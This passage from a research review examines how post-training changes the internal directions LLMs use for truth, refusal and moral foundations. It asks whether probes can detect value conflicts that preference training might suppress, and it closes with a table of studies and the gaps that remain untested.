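Training can also change how a model encodes a concept, which affects the choice of probe. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with fully post-trained versions and with some that had been further trained only on example answers. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed much the same, and it worked for steering when moved from one version to another. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed. One learned from the post-trained model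 worked in the base model, but one learned from the base model had limited effect in the post-trained model.

A conflict direction might behave either way. If it changes as the refusal direction did, a probe trained on the base model could fail on the trained model, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the conflict had disappeared. She should train a new probe on each version and test each probe on the other version.

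The best comparison of this kind for moral content is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which studied seven base models and the instruction-trained version of each. Its directions separate violations of five moral foundations from breaches of ordinary social convention. Sentences about such breaches are a better control than neutral text because they also describe someone breaking a norm.

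All seven base models already separated the five moral foundations from social convention. Later training increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B, but reduced the separation for every foundation in Qwen2.5-7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Some of that loss may come from the method. Yu and colleagues compared each base model with its later-trained version at the layer where the base model did best, so a foundation that had moved to another layer would look weaker than it was.

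They also steered each model along its moral directions and measured the change in its answers to a moral questionnaire. In the Qwen models, steering had two to four times as much effect before instruction training as after it. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it had more effect after training. The Qwen result comes closest to suppression in these studies, because the directions remained readable but had less influence on the answers. But in Qwen2.5-7B the directions were also less distinct after training, so training may have partly erased them. Each questionnaire item concerned a single moral foundation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two foundations conflict.

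*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that preference training sharply reduced entropy on factual questions and turned harmless uncertainty into confident errors. Training on contested comparisons might similarly turn conflict into firm verdicts. But Du and colleagues could not trace the difference in confidence between base and trained models to "entropy neurons", which earlier research had linked to uncertainty, so a developer can't assume that there is a known component to inspect.

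### What researchers have not yet tested

The table compares the main studies with the evidence that suppression would require.

| Study | What the probes or directions concern | Before and after training | Main control | Effect of altering the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Disagreement between two ethical frameworks | No | Rewording, which the probes failed | Changed A/B preference, not accuracy |
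| Reblitz-Richardson | Dilemmas | No, base models only | Neutral text | Not tested for dilemmas |
| Yu and colleagues | Single moral foundations | Yes | Breaches of social convention | Changed questionnaire answers |
| Du and colleagues | Truth and refusal | Yes | Several datasets and models | Truth direction transferred, refusal mostly one way |
| Lee and colleagues | Toxicity | Yes | Non-toxic comments | Toxic text returned |

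Some of these studies compare models before and after training, and two others look for conflicts between values, but none does both. A limited search found no study that follows a value conflict through preference training, though one may exist. It also found no probe for moral conflict that had been tested against texts that mention the same two values in harmony. That control is the easiest gap to fill, because it needs only new texts and an open model.

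The next step is to separate the effects of preference training from those of other training. Most instruction-trained models have learned from example answers as well as from comparisons, so the changes that Yu and colleagues found could have come from either. Du and colleagues included intermediate models but did not study values. To find out whether majority labels in particular suppress conflict, a developer would have to train copies of one intermediate model on the same contested comparisons, with different labels for each copy.

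Even a reliable conflict probe would not show whether a model treats the two answers as incomparable or weighs them on a single scale. The small improvement test could also help here. If adding a checklist to A shifts the model's internal preference between A and B as much as it shifts the preference between A and a reworded copy of A, the model is probably using a single scale. None of these studies ran that test on a model's activations.
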